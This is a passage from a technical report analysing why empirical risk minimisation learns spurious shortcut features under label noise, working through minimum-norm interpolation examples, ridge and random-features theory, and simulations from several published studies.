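A small example settles these questions for one set of assumptions. The calculation is original to this report. Let the invariant feature equal the true label and the spurious feature equal the background, both coded as ±1 and without feature noise. The training examples' nuisance vectors are perpendicular to each other and have squared length S = 100. There are n = 1,000 examples with γ = 0.99, label noise is applied after the shortcut, and every kind of example appears in its expected proportion.

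Let mᵢ be the part of example i's score, measured against its recorded label, that comes from the two features. If mᵢ is below 1, the nuisance features must supply the rest, at a price of (1 − mᵢ)²/S. Multiplying the total squared norm by S/n shows that the minimum-norm solution minimises

(S/n)(w_inv² + w_spu²) + (1/n) Σᵢ max(0, 1 − mᵢ)²

The nuisance features no longer appear explicitly. The first term acts like a penalty on large feature weights, although the training objective contains no such penalty. *Guarded Block Transfers for Polytope Distance* (Gupta, 2026) uses the same equivalence, in which giving each training point its own extra coordinate turns a classifier that tolerates errors at a squared penalty into one that fits every point. *Spurious Correlations in High Dimensional Regression* (Bombari and Mondelli, 2025) proves a related equivalence between overparameterised regression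 with random features and linear regression with a penalty on the weights.

The problem now splits in two. Write M = w_inv + w_spu for the score that the features give the true label of a majority example, and m = w_inv − w_spu for the corresponding score of a minority example. Since w_inv² + w_spu² = (M² + m²)/2, each score can be found separately. For the minority one minimises

(S/2n)m² + (1 − γ)[(1 − η)(1 − m)² + η(1 + m)²]

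where the second squared term comes from the mislabelled examples. Setting the derivative to zero gives

m = (1 − 2η) · (1 − γ)/(1 − γ + S/2n)

The majority score is the same expression with γ in place of 1 − γ. Here S/2n is 0.05, so

M = 0.952(1 − 2η) and m = (1 − 2η)/6

The minority score is much smaller because the minority is only 1% of the training set. A group with a 5% share would score about half of the full 1 − 2η, and rarer groups would score less.

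The nuisance weights that fit the training set have a squared norm of about 10(1 − 0.991(1 − 2η)²). They don't help classify a new example, but they still contribute to its score. If the new nuisance vector consists of N independent Gaussian numbers, each with variance S/N, this contribution has mean zero and a standard deviation of √(S/N) times the norm of the nuisance weights. A new example is misclassified when this contribution outweighs M or m. The table gives the results for N = 100,000.

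| Noise rate η | Majority score M | Minority score m | Squared norm of nuisance weights | Majority test error | Minority test error |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.952 | 0.167 | 0.09 | 0% | 0% |
| 0.1 | 0.762 | 0.133 | 3.66 | 0% | 1.4% |
| 0.25 | 0.476 | 0.083 | 7.52 | 0% | 17% |
| 0.4 | 0.190 | 0.033 | 9.60 | 2.6% | 37% |

Minority error rises steeply with the noise rate, even though the classifier does not rely more on the shortcut relative to the invariant feature (the ratio w_spu/w_inv is 0.70 at every noise rate). Noise multiplies both weights by 1 − 2η and enlarges the nuisance weights, so the useful part of the score on each new example shrinks while the random part grows. Minority examples are the first to be misclassified because their margin was small even without noise.

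Using the expected proportions slightly understates the minority error, because with only ten minority examples the number of wrong labels varies from one training set to the next, and an unlucky draw can make m zero or negative. Averaged over these draws, the minority error is about 3%, 20% and 38% at the three positive noise rates.

### The theorem's condition in this example

Theorem 4.2 does not predict this failure, in which minority error reaches 37%. Without noise, the smallest squared norm is 0.91 for a classifier that ignores the spurious feature (the invariant classifier) and 1.27 for one that ignores the invariant feature. At noise rate η, the gap is 0.36(1 − 2η)². It shrinks as noise rises, but the invariant classifier still has the smaller norm at every noise rate below one half, so the theorem's condition is never met.

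The minimum-norm solution is not purely invariant either. A little weight on the spurious feature raises the scores of 99% of the correctly labelled examples, which reduces the squared norm needed for memorisation by more than the weight adds. Without noise, the best mixture has a squared norm of 0.56. ERM therefore avoids the purely invariant classifier here, as the theorem concludes, even though the theorem's condition does not hold. At η = 0, this does not harm the minority.

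Making the spurious feature larger changes which extreme has the smaller norm once that feature is about 1.33 times as large as the invariant one. This threshold does not depend on η. Both classifiers reduce their feature weights as the labels become less reliable, so the reduction in norm from using the larger feature and the increase from extra memorisation both shrink in proportion to (1 − 2η)². In this example, noise therefore cannot change which extreme has the smaller norm in the way the theorem suggests.

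The exact proportionality holds because no training example reaches a score of 1 from the two features alone, so the nuisance features have to make up the difference for every example. With noisier or stronger features, some examples exceed 1 without their nuisance features and drop out of the calculation, so the ratio of the weights can change with η. In Qiao and Low's simulation, which uses noisy features, the decision boundary tilts towards the shortcut as η increases.

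### How many nuisance features there are

The random part of a new score depends on the ratio of training examples to nuisance features. Its variance is

(n/N)(1 − 0.991(1 − 2η)²)

and S has cancelled out of the first factor. If N rises from 100,000 to 1,000,000 while S stays at 100, minority error falls from 17% to 0.1% at η = 0.25 and from 37% to 14% at η = 0.4. A model with more nuisance features spreads the memorised noise over more directions, and a new example is less likely to pick it up.

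This is an instance of benign overfitting, in which a model fits every wrong label and still predicts well. *Finite-sample Analysis of Interpolating Linear Classifiers in the Overparameterized Regime* (Chatterji and Long, 2020) proves that a maximum-margin classifier trained on noisy labels can come close to the lowest possible average error if it is sufficiently overparameterised. The result holds even if an adversary chooses which labels to corrupt, provided that the corrupted fraction is small enough. But *Benign Overfitting in Classification* (2022) shows, for two Gaussian classes, that overfitting can be harmful when mild overparameterisation is combined with label noise.

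Hashimoto, Volgushev and Zwiernik (2025), in *Universality of Benign Overfitting in Binary Linear Classification*, identify the part of the error that label noise causes. They study inputs of the form yμ + z, where μ is the signal and the random vectors z are nearly perpendicular to one another. Their upper bound on the error against noisy test labels is η plus several terms, all divided by (1 − 2η)². One of these terms is proportional to η and does not depend on the length of μ. For nuisance vectors like those in the example, this term is proportional to ηn/N.

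A stronger signal thus cannot remove the effect of the noise, because it pushes correctly labelled examples further onto the correct side of the boundary and mislabelled ones further onto the wrong side, and the classifier has to fit both. Without label noise, the bound keeps falling as the signal grows. Hashimoto and colleagues prove upper and lower bounds with the same behaviour in a more restricted setting, so a loose proof does not explain it.

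Their model contains no spurious feature, and neither result measures error separately for each group. In the worked example at η = 0.25, the model misclassifies one minority example in six. Its average error on clean test labels is still only 0.2% if the test set has the same 99-to-1 mix as the training set, which looks benign. Since M is 5.7 times as large as m, the model needs about 33 times as many nuisance features to reach a given error on the minority as on the majority.

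More training data also helps if the model grows with it. Raising n to 10,000 lowers S/2n to 0.005 and quadruples the minority score to two thirds of 1 − 2η. If N also increases tenfold, minority error at η = 0.25 falls from 17% to below 0.01%. This supports the third limit of Theorem 4.2, although the improvement comes from a wider minority margin and the order of the two extreme norms stays the same.

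Changing the loss can protect the minority without more data. *On how to avoid exacerbating spurious correlations when models are overparameterized* (2022) analyses a loss that adjusts the margin for each group. When a small fraction of the labels are flipped, an interpolating model trained with this loss can still have a worst-group error that approaches the noise rate as the dimension grows. The guarantee requires the signal to grow with the dimension and the training set to grow much more slowly.

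The worked example shows why such a loss can help. Suppose training requires a score of 6 instead of 1 from every minority example. The minority score m rises sixfold, to 1 − 2η, while the nuisance weights grow only moderately because few examples are affected. At η = 0.4 and N = 100,000, minority error falls from 37% to 4% and majority error rises from 2.6% to about 5%, while the model still fits every incorrect label.

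### Where the wrong labels fall

Label noise in the majority and label noise in the minority affect the minority differently. Wrong labels in the majority leave m unchanged at 0.167 but account for nearly all of the growth in the nuisance weights, because the majority contains 99% of the examples. Wrong labels in the minority reduce m and add very little to the nuisance weights.

At a noise rate of 0.25 and N = 100,000, noise in the majority alone produces a minority error of 2.7%. Noise in the minority alone produces almost none, as long as the flips occur in their expected proportion. Together they produce 17%, because the margin is then smaller and the random part is larger. The counts in Theorem 4.2 don't capture the effect of majority noise alone, since majority noise cancels out of them.

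### A larger shortcut, and noise before the shortcut

In the example so far, both features have the same size. If the spurious feature is three times as large, it needs only a third of the weight to contribute the same score, and the minority score becomes −0.31(1 − 2η). This is negative even without noise, so the model follows the background and misclassifies nearly every minority example. The result agrees with the earlier condition for clean labels, that the model follows the shortcut when 1/c² + 4k/S is below 1. With k = 10 exceptions and S = 100, that sum is 1.4 for features of equal size and 0.51 for c = 3.

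Label noise then reduces the minority error, from 100% without noise to 96% at η = 0.25 and 74% at η = 0.4, because the random part of the score sometimes outweighs the features when they point to the wrong label. Noise pushes every group's error towards 50%, which harms the minority if it starts on the right side of the boundary and helps it slightly if it starts on the wrong side. A rise in minority error with η therefore does not prove that the model relies more on the shortcut.

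If the noise comes before the shortcut, however, dependence on the shortcut grows with the noise rate. With features of equal size and all other values as before, w_spu is 0.70 times w_inv at η = 0, 4 times at η = 0.1 and 12 times at η = 0.25. The two weights are equal at η = 1 − γ = 0.01. Above that rate, the score on examples whose background disagrees with their true class is negative, and at η = 0.1 it is −0.57. The model misclassifies nearly all of these examples, and adding nuisance features would not help, because the two features together give the wrong answer.

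## Theory under other assumptions: finite training, regression and nonlinear networks

The norm comparisons so far assume a linear classifier, training that never stops, and nuisance features that let the model memorise each example separately. ERM can still rely on the shortcut when one of these assumptions fails, but why it does so, and how label noise contributes, varies from case to case.

### When the invariant feature predicts every label

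Nagarajan, Andreassen and Neyshabur (2020), in *Understanding the failure modes of out-of-distribution generalization*, look for the easiest data on which ERM still fails. They require the invariant features to predict every label perfectly, which rules out label noise. The shortcut takes only two values, −B and +B, and is independent of the invariant features given the label.

The smallest such dataset has four points and a single invariant feature equal to y. Let u = w_inv be the score this feature contributes, and q = B·w_spu the score the shortcut contributes to a majority example. Because the dataset has no nuisance features, the minimum-norm solution has u = 1 and q = 0 at every correlation strength below 1, as shown earlier, so it ignores the shortcut. If ERM fails on real images whose shapes determine the label, this analysis must leave out some cause of the failure. Nagarajan and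 colleagues identify two causes, which they call geometric skew and statistical skew.

Geometric skew comes from the variety of real examples. Let V be the smallest norm of any weights that give every training example a score of at least 1 without using the shortcut, and let v be the same quantity for the minority alone. The full training set adds constraints to those from the minority, so V cannot be smaller than v. Nagarajan and colleagues found that the norm keeps growing with sample size on handwritten digits and on CIFAR-10, a set of small colour photographs. They don't explain the growth, but suspect that larger samples contain more of the rare, hard examples.

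Now compare two ways of fitting everything. With q = 1, only the minority needs the other features. As before, it is 2 short, and making that up takes weights of norm 2v. The squared norm is

1/B² + 4v²

provided that the weights fitted to the minority do not push majority examples below zero, which was roughly true of the image data. Any classifier with a smaller q needs at least 1 − q from the other features on every example, so its norm is at least (1 − q)V. The minimum-norm solution cannot cost more than the shortcut classifier. If B is large enough for 1/B² to be negligible, this gives

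q ≥ 1 − 2v/V

Changing the background of a majority example lowers its score by 2q. An example that scored exactly 1 ends up on the wrong side of the boundary once q exceeds one half, and the bound guarantees this when v is less than a quarter of V. (The published theorem has the square root of v/V in place of v/V. That version is weaker than what the proof delivers, and would require v to be below a sixteenth of V.)

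There is also an upper limit on q. The other features must contribute 1 + q on the minority examples, so (1 + q)v ≤ V, which gives q ≤ V/v − 1. If the minority is as hard to separate as the whole training set (v = V), the shortcut gets no weight.

Memorisation is a special case of this argument, because V counts everything in the input except the shortcut, including nuisance features. When each example needs its own nuisance weights, the squared norm grows in proportion to the number of examples and v/V equals √(1 − γ), which is 0.22 at γ = 0.95 and falls below a quarter once γ passes 0.9375. The argument requires only that the norm grow with the sample size, so the nuisance vectors need not be perpendicular. One can measure this growth on real data.

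### When training stops early

Statistical skew appears even in the four-point dataset, where the maximum-margin classifier is faultless. Nagarajan and colleagues use the exponential loss, e^(−score), which behaves like the logistic loss once scores are large. The average loss is

e^(−u) · [γe^(−q) + (1 − γ)e^q]

and gradient descent with very small steps changes q at the rate

B²e^(−u) · [γe^(−q) − (1 − γ)e^q]

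Starting from zero, q rises until the bracket vanishes, at q = ½ ln(γ/(1 − γ)), and never goes beyond that point. Nothing pulls it back down either. It becomes negligible only because u keeps growing, and u grows like ln t, where t is the number of steps times the step size. The shortcut's share of the score, q/u, therefore shrinks roughly like

½ ln(γ/(1 − γ)) / ln t

With B = 1 and γ = 0.95, q/u is 0.24 at t = 1,000 and still 0.11 at t = 1,000,000. With γ = 0.99, the figures are 0.43 and 0.19. Convergence to the maximum-margin direction was already known to be slow, and this result shows that a stronger correlation makes it slower.

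Leftover weight on the shortcut does not always cause errors. With B = 1, u grows faster than q throughout training, so the model always classifies the minority correctly. With B = 3 and γ = 0.95, it misclassifies the minority until t reaches about 7.6, or about 7,600 steps at a step size of 0.001. Statistical skew alone therefore causes errors mainly when the shortcut is large, or is larger in deployment than in training.

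To isolate this cause in neural networks, Nagarajan and colleagues made two copies of every image, one whose shortcut agreed with the label and one whose shortcut disagreed. They then repeated the agreeing copies until they outnumbered the disagreeing ones ten to one. Repetition adds no constraints, so it creates no geometric skew. Networks trained on the repeated set still relied more on the shortcut, both on digits and on CIFAR-10.

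Label noise removes this second cause unless the model can memorise the flipped labels. Suppose a fraction η of the labels in the four-point dataset flip after the shortcut is in place. A model with only two weights can no longer fit every label, and the logistic loss has its minimum at u = ln((1 − η)/η) and q = 0. Gradient descent approaches a finite minimum of this kind exponentially fast, so the leftover weight on the shortcut soon disappears. If the model also has nuisance features that let it memorise the flipped labels, the data are separable again and the slow convergence returns.

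### Interpolation without a preference for small weights

Could a different algorithm, one that does not seek the smallest norm, interpolate without using the shortcut? Wald, Yona and colleagues (2022), in *Malign Overfitting*, prove that in one simple setting no algorithm can. The training data come from two environments, such as two hospitals, and the learner knows which example came from which. An input is

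x = yμ_inv + θyμ_spu + noise

where μ_inv and μ_spu are perpendicular vectors in random directions, with lengths r_inv and r_spu, and the noise is Gaussian with variance 1/d in each of d dimensions. The shortcut has θ = 1 in the first environment and some other value of θ in the second. The robust error is the highest error over all test values of θ from −1 to 1. In this model, several common definitions of invariance and fairness reduce to the same demand, that w be perpendicular to μ_spu.

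The theorem covers classifiers whose normalised margin, the smallest training score divided by ‖w‖, exceeds some ρ. The value of ρ can be as small as one likes. For any two samples of more than 65 examples each, there are signal lengths and a dimension for which three statements hold, each with probability at least 99%:

- A two-stage method that does not interpolate achieves a robust error as low as one likes.
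- A simple average of the training examples, each multiplied by its label, interpolates.
- Every learned classifier that interpolates with margin ρ has a robust error of at least one half.

The third statement follows from what interpolation demands of individual examples. Since the signals point in random directions, only the part of w built from the training data carries information about them, so one can write w = Σᵢ βᵢyᵢxᵢ and scale it to length 1. In high dimensions the inputs are nearly perpendicular and have length close to 1, so example i scores roughly βᵢ, and every βᵢ must be at least about ρ. Let b₁ and b₂ be the sums of the βᵢ in the two environments. Then

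w·μ_inv ≈ (b₁ + b₂) r_inv² and w·μ_spu ≈ (b₁ + θb₂) r_spu²

Take θ = 0, so that the shortcut is simply absent from the second environment. An invariant classifier would need b₁ = 0, but interpolation forces b₁ to be at least n₁ρ, where n₁ and n₂ are the two sample sizes. Every example fitted in the first environment brings a little of the shortcut with it. As w has length 1, b₂ can be at most about √n₂, and so

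w·μ_spu / w·μ_inv ≥ (r_spu²/r_inv²) / (1 + √n₂/(n₁ρ))

Once this ratio reaches 1, some test value of θ cancels the invariant signal completely and the error is one half. The classifier w = μ_inv is invariant and interpolates the training data, but no algorithm can identify it from that data.

This proof does not rely on the preference for small weights, so it also covers training with group weights or invariance penalties, as long as the result interpolates. The data contain no flipped labels. The two-stage method avoids this failure because it fits one classifier to each environment and then uses held-out data only to choose the two numbers that combine them, which are too few to memorise the data.

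### An interpolating rule that succeeds

*On how to avoid exacerbating spurious correlations when models are overparameterized* seems to prove the opposite, and with wrong labels in the training set. Its VS-loss (short for vector-scaling) for an example with score s in group g is

ω_g log(1 + exp(−Δ_g s + ι_g))

The weight ω_g and the constant ι_g affect early training but not the final direction, for the same reason that ordinary reweighting fails. The factor Δ_g does affect the final direction, because it multiplies the score. Gradient descent converges to the smallest weights for which every example in each group g scores at least 1/Δ_g. The theorem sets Δ_g close to the group's share of the training set, so if the minority group makes up 5% of the set, its examples have to score at least about 20, while majority examples have to score at least about 1.05.

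The two theorems make different assumptions. In the table, R is the sum of the squared lengths of the two signals when the noise has variance 1 in each dimension, c and C are constants, and Q(t) is the probability that a standard Gaussian variable exceeds t.

| | Wald and colleagues | *On how to avoid exacerbating spurious correlations when models are overparameterized* |
|---|---|---|
| Shortcut in the second group | θ above −n₁ρ/√(288n₂), so usually absent or weakly reversed | fully reversed, θ = −1 |
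| Relative strength | spurious signal stronger than the invariant one | invariant signal at least as strong |
| Dimension | at least C·n/(ρn₁r_inv)² | at least C·n² log n and at least C·nR |
| Training rule | any that interpolates with margin ρ | VS-loss with known groups and tuned factors |
| Label noise | none | each label flips with a small constant probability η |
| Result | robust error at least 1/2 | worst-group error at most η + Q(cR/√d) |

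The last bound approaches η when R grows faster than √d, and no classifier can have an error below η if the test labels have the same noise.

The βᵢ explain how both results can be true. In the dimensions that the VS-loss theorem requires, every training example ends up exactly at its required score, so βᵢ is proportional to 1/Δ_g, or n/n_g for a group of n_g examples. Summed over a group, this gives n whatever the group's size, so b₁ = b₂, and with θ = −1 the shortcut's contribution, b₁ − b₂, is zero. Ordinary ERM in the same setting gives all examples the same βᵢ. If the two signals are equally strong, the features then contribute only n_min/n_maj as much to a minority score as to a majority score, which is 1/19 at γ = 0.95.

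Flipped labels reverse the sign of some terms in both sums. On average, this multiplies b₁ and b₂ by the same factor, 1 − 2η, and the cancellation still holds.

This classifier does not contradict the impossibility theorem either. Raising the minority's scores makes w longer, which lowers its normalised margin ρ so much that n₁ρ is less than √n₂. At that margin, the theorem covers only values of θ above about −0.06. It covers a fully reversed shortcut only if n₁ρ exceeds √(288n₂). With the smallest permitted second sample and the largest permitted margin, that requires more than 300,000 examples in the first environment.

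If the shortcut is instead merely absent from the second group, the same balanced sums give w·μ_spu = b₁r_spu² and w·μ_inv = 2b₁r_inv². The VS-loss then fails once r_spu² is at least twice r_inv². To protect the model, a group of examples must contradict the shortcut and have enough influence, because examples that merely lack the shortcut cannot cancel what the others contribute to w·μ_spu.

### Ridge regression

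With squared loss, we can calculate how much of a shortcut a model learns. Bombari and Mondelli study ridge regression, which adds a penalty λ‖w‖² to the average squared error. The label is a weighted sum of d invariant coordinates plus independent label noise of variance σ². Another d spurious coordinates are correlated with the invariant ones but have no effect of their own on the label. This setup is the regression counterpart of noise after the shortcut.

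To measure how much the model relies on the spurious part of an example, they keep that part, replace the invariant part with one drawn independently, and compute the covariance 𝒞 between the model's output and the original label. A model that ignores the spurious part has 𝒞 = 0. When n and d are both large, 𝒞 is close to a formula that depends on the covariance of the features and on an effective penalty τ, which rises with λ.

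The formula is simple if each invariant coordinate has variance 1 and has correlation α with one spurious coordinate of variance s²:

𝒞 = α²τ / [(1 + τ)(1 + τ/s²) − α²]

With no penalty and more examples than features, τ is zero and so is 𝒞. With τ = 0.1 and s = 1, 𝒞 is 0.03 at α = 0.5 and 0.20 at α = 0.9. 𝒞 is positive because the penalty shrinks the weights most in the directions where the data vary least. At α = 0.9, the sum of the two coordinates varies widely and their difference varies very little. The penalty leaves 95% of the weight along the sum but only 50% along the difference, so the model puts a weight of 0.725 on the invariant coordinate and 0.225 on the spurious one, instead of 1 and 0. A very large penalty shrinks all the weights, and 𝒞 falls back towards zero.

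A spurious feature with larger variance increases 𝒞 (to 0.27 for s = 3 in the example). Bombari and Mondelli connect this with the idea that networks are biased towards simple features. A uniform background varies in a few dominant directions, so the largest eigenvalue of its covariance is high. When they evened out the variation in these directions in photographs of boats and trucks, a model trained on them learned less of the background.

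Tuning the penalty λ for the best test loss on data like the training data also makes the model use the shortcut. Bombari and Mondelli prove that, for uncorrelated invariant coordinates of variance 1 and enough examples per feature, the best λ lies in a range where 𝒞 is positive and still rising. When the weights are imperfectly estimated, the spurious feature helps to predict ordinary test examples.

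Label noise affects 𝒞 only through the choice of λ. The formula for 𝒞 at a fixed λ does not contain σ², but the formula for the test loss does, and the λ that minimises the test loss is larger when labels are noisier. For α = 0.9, s = 1 and ten training examples per invariant coordinate, the formulas give a best λ of about 0.02 when σ² = 0.1 and about 0.20 when σ² = 1. This increase in λ raises 𝒞 from 0.08 to 0.26, which means the model depends more on the shortcut.

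### Overparameterisation as a hidden penalty

Bombari and Mondelli carry the analysis over to a random-features model, a two-layer network whose first layer stays at its random starting values. It has p trainable weights, with p much larger than n. On new inputs its predictions approach those of linear ridge regression with the penalty

λ̃ = (2d/n)(μ̃²/μ₁²) + 2dλ/(μ₁²p)

where μ₁ measures the linear part of the network's activation function and μ̃² the size of its nonlinear part. Even with λ = 0 the first term remains, so a network trained without any penalty behaves as if it had one and picks up the shortcut.

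The hidden penalty comes from memorisation. The dot products between the network's internal representations of the training examples are close to those of a linear model, except that each example's product with itself is larger by an amount proportional to μ̃². The nonlinearity gives each example a direction of its own, which the network can use to memorise it, as the linear classifiers use the nuisance features. With d = 400 and n = 2,000, the common activation function tanh gives λ̃ of about 0.05 and a clearly positive 𝒞. An almost linear activation gives λ̃ of about 0.005 and 𝒞 close to zero.

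This equivalence holds however the labels arise, including when they are noisy. It applies only to networks that are already very wide, and at λ = 0 the penalty does not depend on p. It therefore explains why wide networks differ from linear regression, but does not predict that widening them further worsens the failure. More data reduces the penalty, which is proportional to 1/n.

*How Spurious Features Are Memorized* (Bombari and Mondelli, 2024), an earlier paper by the same two researchers, measures the memorisation of features that are independent of the label, which this report calls nuisance features. Suppose a new input shares its nuisance part with a training example. Adding that example to the training set changes the prediction on the new input by a constant multiple of the example's residual, the gap between its recorded label and what the model would have predicted without it.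 The labels may be noisy, and a wrong label usually leaves a larger residual than a correct one, so the model memorises it more strongly.

### A network that learns its own features

*SGD Provably Prioritizes a Shortcut Spurious Feature in the XOR Model* (June 2026) analyses a two-layer network in which both layers are trained, whereas the random-features model keeps the first layer fixed. Each input is a list of d numbers, all +1 or −1. The true label is the exclusive-or (XOR) of the first two numbers, so it depends on whether they differ. The third number is the shortcut and equals the label with probability γ, and the rest are random. There is no label noise.

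Neither of the first two numbers is correlated with the label on its own, so a network near its small starting weights gets almost no gradient towards the XOR rule. The third number, the shortcut, has a correlation of 2γ − 1 with the label, so the network can learn it from the first step. Both features grow exponentially at first, but the shortcut has a head start of order √d. Once the shortcut classifies the majority examples with a large margin, the gradient from those examples shrinks and the XOR feature grows more slowly.

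The theorem assumes that the minority share, 1 − γ, is much smaller than 1/log d. Training uses stochastic gradient descent, with a fresh batch of somewhat more than d examples at each step. With suitable starting weights, training uses d times a power of log d examples in total, about as many as a network needs to learn XOR when there is no shortcut. After this training, with high probability, the error is at most d^(−C) on the majority and at least 1 − d^(−C) on the minority, for a constant C.

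The cause is closer to statistical skew, because training stops while the network still relies more on the shortcut than on the core feature. Memorisation cannot be responsible, because the network trains on each example only once and so has no fixed training set to interpolate.

A fixed γ gives the network a way out. The shortcut then stops growing when its margin reaches about ln(γ/(1 − γ)), and the minority examples keep supplying a gradient that favours XOR. In an idealised version with a single neuron, the XOR feature grows at a rate of

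2γ(1 − γ) ln(γ/(1 − γ))

which is 0.28 at γ = 0.95, 0.09 at γ = 0.99 and 0.014 at γ = 0.999. The network would thus need roughly three times as long at 0.99 as at 0.95, and twenty times as long at 0.999. In simulations with d = 100 and a large enough minority, the full network did eventually learn XOR and classified both groups correctly. It kept the shortcut as well, in a separate set of neurons.

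## Simulations: varying one cause at a time

A simulation can change one property of the data while holding everything else fixed. This is rarely possible with real datasets, whose groups also differ in difficulty, variety and labelling errors. Three simulations with simple classifiers test parts of the theory. The first varies the group sizes and the noise in the features, the second varies the noise rate, and the third enlarges a training set that contains wrong labels. The last two give conflicting results on whether more data helps.

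### Group sizes and feature noise

Sagawa and colleagues generated 3,000 training examples with 200 input dimensions. The first 100 dimensions are invariant features, each equal to the label y plus Gaussian noise of variance 100. The other 100 are spurious features, each equal to the spurious attribute a plus noise of variance 1. The correlation strength is 0.9, so 300 examples are exceptions, and every label is correct. The classifier is a random-features model, like the one Bombari and Mondelli analysed, and fits a logistic regression to m random features. Raising m enlarges the model without changing the data. In the main experiments, the loss weights all four groups equally.

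A model too small to fit the training set had the lowest worst-group error, 28.5%. Worst-group error levelled off at about 55% for highly overparameterised models, although their average error was lower than that of the small models. The overparameterised models fitted both groups perfectly in training and did very well on new majority examples, but not on new minority examples.

Sagawa and colleagues then changed one property of the data at a time:

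- **Group sizes.** With γ = 0.5, so that the groups were balanced, large models had a lower worst-group error than any small one. Raising γ increased the worst-group error of small and large models alike.
- **Noise in the spurious features.** Small models beat large ones only when the spurious features were at least as informative as the invariant features. Making the spurious features more informative hurt large models and had little effect on small ones.
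- **No shortcut.** When zero-mean noise replaced the spurious features, the best worst-group error came from an overparameterised model.

Increasing model size therefore raised the worst-group error only when the majority group was large and the shortcut was informative. This result comes from reweighted training. Under plain ERM, the worst-group error stayed above 48% at every model size, while the average error fell to 9.0% with 9,000 random features.

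Plain ERM fails even in small models because the spurious part of the input predicts the label better than the invariant part does, as in Colored MNIST. Averaged over its 100 dimensions, the invariant part equals y plus noise of variance 1, so the average has the wrong sign in 16% of examples. The average of the spurious part gives a almost without error, and a differs from y in only 10% of examples. With unlimited data and no memorisation, the classifier that minimises the average loss would still misclassify 54% of the minority and 1.8% of the majority, or 7.0% of all examples. Plain ERM's error rates were close to these.

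The experiments with weight penalties support the same conclusion. At m = 10,000, Sagawa and colleagues tried penalties from 10⁻⁹ to 100. Plain ERM did badly on the worst group at every strength, even when the penalty prevented the model from fitting the training set. Like Theorem 1, this simulation explains why reweighting stops working in large models, but not why plain ERM fails.

The random-features model has no separate nuisance features and must memorise examples through the noise in its inputs. Sagawa and colleagues checked whether this difference matters by running the linear model from their theorem with matching noise levels (σ²_inv = 1, σ²_spu = 0.01 and S = 1). The two models' worst-group errors agreed when both models were heavily overparameterised. The errors differed for small models, because a few random projections cannot represent the invariant rule well.

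### Flipped labels with equally good features

Qiao and Low removed the difference in noise between the invariant and spurious features. Each example has five invariant features equal to y plus noise of variance 0.25, five spurious features equal to a plus noise of the same variance, and 3,000 nuisance features. With n = 1,000 and γ = 0.99, the training set contains ten exceptions. They add label noise after generating the spurious features. The classifier is a logistic regression with a small penalty on the squared norm of the weights.

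In this design, the shortcut adds almost no information about the label once the five invariant features are known, because their average has the wrong sign in fewer than one example in 100,000. With unlimited data, the best classifier would misclassify about 0.004% of the minority at any noise rate below one half, so any larger minority error comes from training on a finite set.

The minority error was close to zero without label noise, but increased much more than the majority error as the noise rate rose. Qiao and Low plotted the decision boundary for a version with one invariant and one spurious feature, changing only the noise rate on a fixed training set. As the noise rate rose, the boundary tilted to depend more on the spurious feature. The errors followed the same pattern when a random projection mixed all the input dimensions, so the result does not depend on each feature having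 its own coordinate.

With noisy features, the worked example from the section on label noise can explain the tilt, because the ratio of the two feature weights then changes with η. The calculation below uses Qiao and Low's values and assumes that S = 1, that the nuisance vectors are perpendicular, and that each kind of example appears in its expected proportion.

With clean labels, the ten features alone give nearly every example a score above 1. Variation above 1 carries no penalty, and the spurious features get about 0.2 times the weight of the invariant ones. At noise rates of 0.1 and above, the wrong labels reduce the feature weights until almost every example falls short of 1. The nuisance weights must then make up the difference, which adds a penalty that grows with the square of the shortfall. Noise in the features makes these shortfalls more uneven, which raises the total penalty.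 Spreading the weight over both sets of features averages out some of that noise, so the ratio of spurious to invariant weight rises to about 0.55.

Label noise can therefore increase reliance on the shortcut even when both features are equally good. Theorem 4.2 does not describe this mechanism, which depends on noise in the features.

The same calculation predicts errors of about 2% on the majority and 27% on the minority at η = 0.1, and 17% and 39% at η = 0.25. These figures are rough because the calculation leaves out the small overlaps between nuisance vectors, which add up when there are only three nuisance features per example.

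Qiao and Low also compared the norms of two classifiers, one trained without the spurious features and the other without the invariant features. The spurious classifier had the larger norm at η = 0 but tended to have the smaller one as noise increased. They present this as support for Theorem 4.2, but it is hard to reconcile with their design. The two sets of features match in number, size and noise, so the two classifiers solve the same problem with slightly different labels. The spurious classifier has slightly more examples to memorise, so it should have a slightly larger norm at every noise rate, as it does in the worked example. The expected gap is small, and with ten minority examples and at most ten runs per setting, chance could have reversed it.

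Finally, Qiao and Low enlarged the training set, which reduced the error in both groups despite the label noise. They had expected this from the factor n in their theorem.

### Label noise and a shift in the nuisance features

In benchmarks, models that are more accurate on data like their training data are usually also more accurate on data from elsewhere. Salaudeen, Zhang and colleagues (2025) show in *Aggregation Hides Out-of-Distribution Generalization Failures from Spurious Correlations* that this pattern can be an artefact of pooling different kinds of test example. Sanyal, Hu and colleagues (2024) argue in *Accuracy on the wrong line* that label noise can reverse the pattern.

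Their simulation has 300 input dimensions. One carries the signal, and the other 299 are nuisance features with mean 0 and variance 0.1. There is no shortcut, so there are no majority or minority groups. By default, 20% of the training labels are wrong. The classifier is a logistic regression with an L1 penalty, which is proportional to the sum of the weights' absolute values and sets some weights exactly to zero.

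Sanyal and colleagues measure accuracy on two kinds of new example, both with clean labels. The first kind comes from the training distribution. For the second, they look at the trained model's weights and move the mean of each nuisance feature by 0.25 in the direction that lowers the score. They repeat this for each trained model, so every model faces its own shift. On average, the shift lowers the score of every example by

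0.25 × (sum of the absolute nuisance weights)

This moves positive examples towards the wrong side of the boundary and negative examples further onto the correct side. A model that misclassifies every positive example can still classify the negative ones correctly, so the lowest accuracy under this shift is about 50%.

Without label noise, more training data improved accuracy on both kinds of example. With noise, more data raised accuracy on the training distribution and lowered accuracy under the shift, at every penalty strength Sanyal and colleagues tried. The number of non-zero nuisance weights and their average size also grew with the training set, and grew faster at higher noise rates.

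Their Theorem 1 connects these weights to the errors. Let k be the number of non-zero nuisance weights, t the smallest of their absolute values and M the largest. Let A measure how well the shift lines up against the weights: it is the average drop in score divided by the sum of the absolute nuisance weights, which makes it 0.25 in the simulation. Let C be the highest score of any example that the model classifies as positive, and σ the random spread of the shift in each feature. If C is below tAk, the shift flips each of these positive predictions with probability at least

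1 − exp(−k(tA − C/k)² / (2σ²M²))

With the other quantities fixed, a model with more non-zero nuisance weights is more likely to fail.

Theorem 1 takes the weights as given. Sanyal and colleagues prove Proposition 3 to argue that label noise produces them. The proposition applies to linear regression, in particular to the interpolating solution with the smallest squared norm. If the nuisance features can fit the noise only with large weights, at least one nuisance weight in this solution is large. But Theorem 1 needs a lower bound on every non-zero nuisance weight, and the simulation uses an L1 penalty rather than the squared norm. The proposition also doesn't establish how the weights change with the size of the training set, so the claim that more data makes the problem worse rests on experiments.

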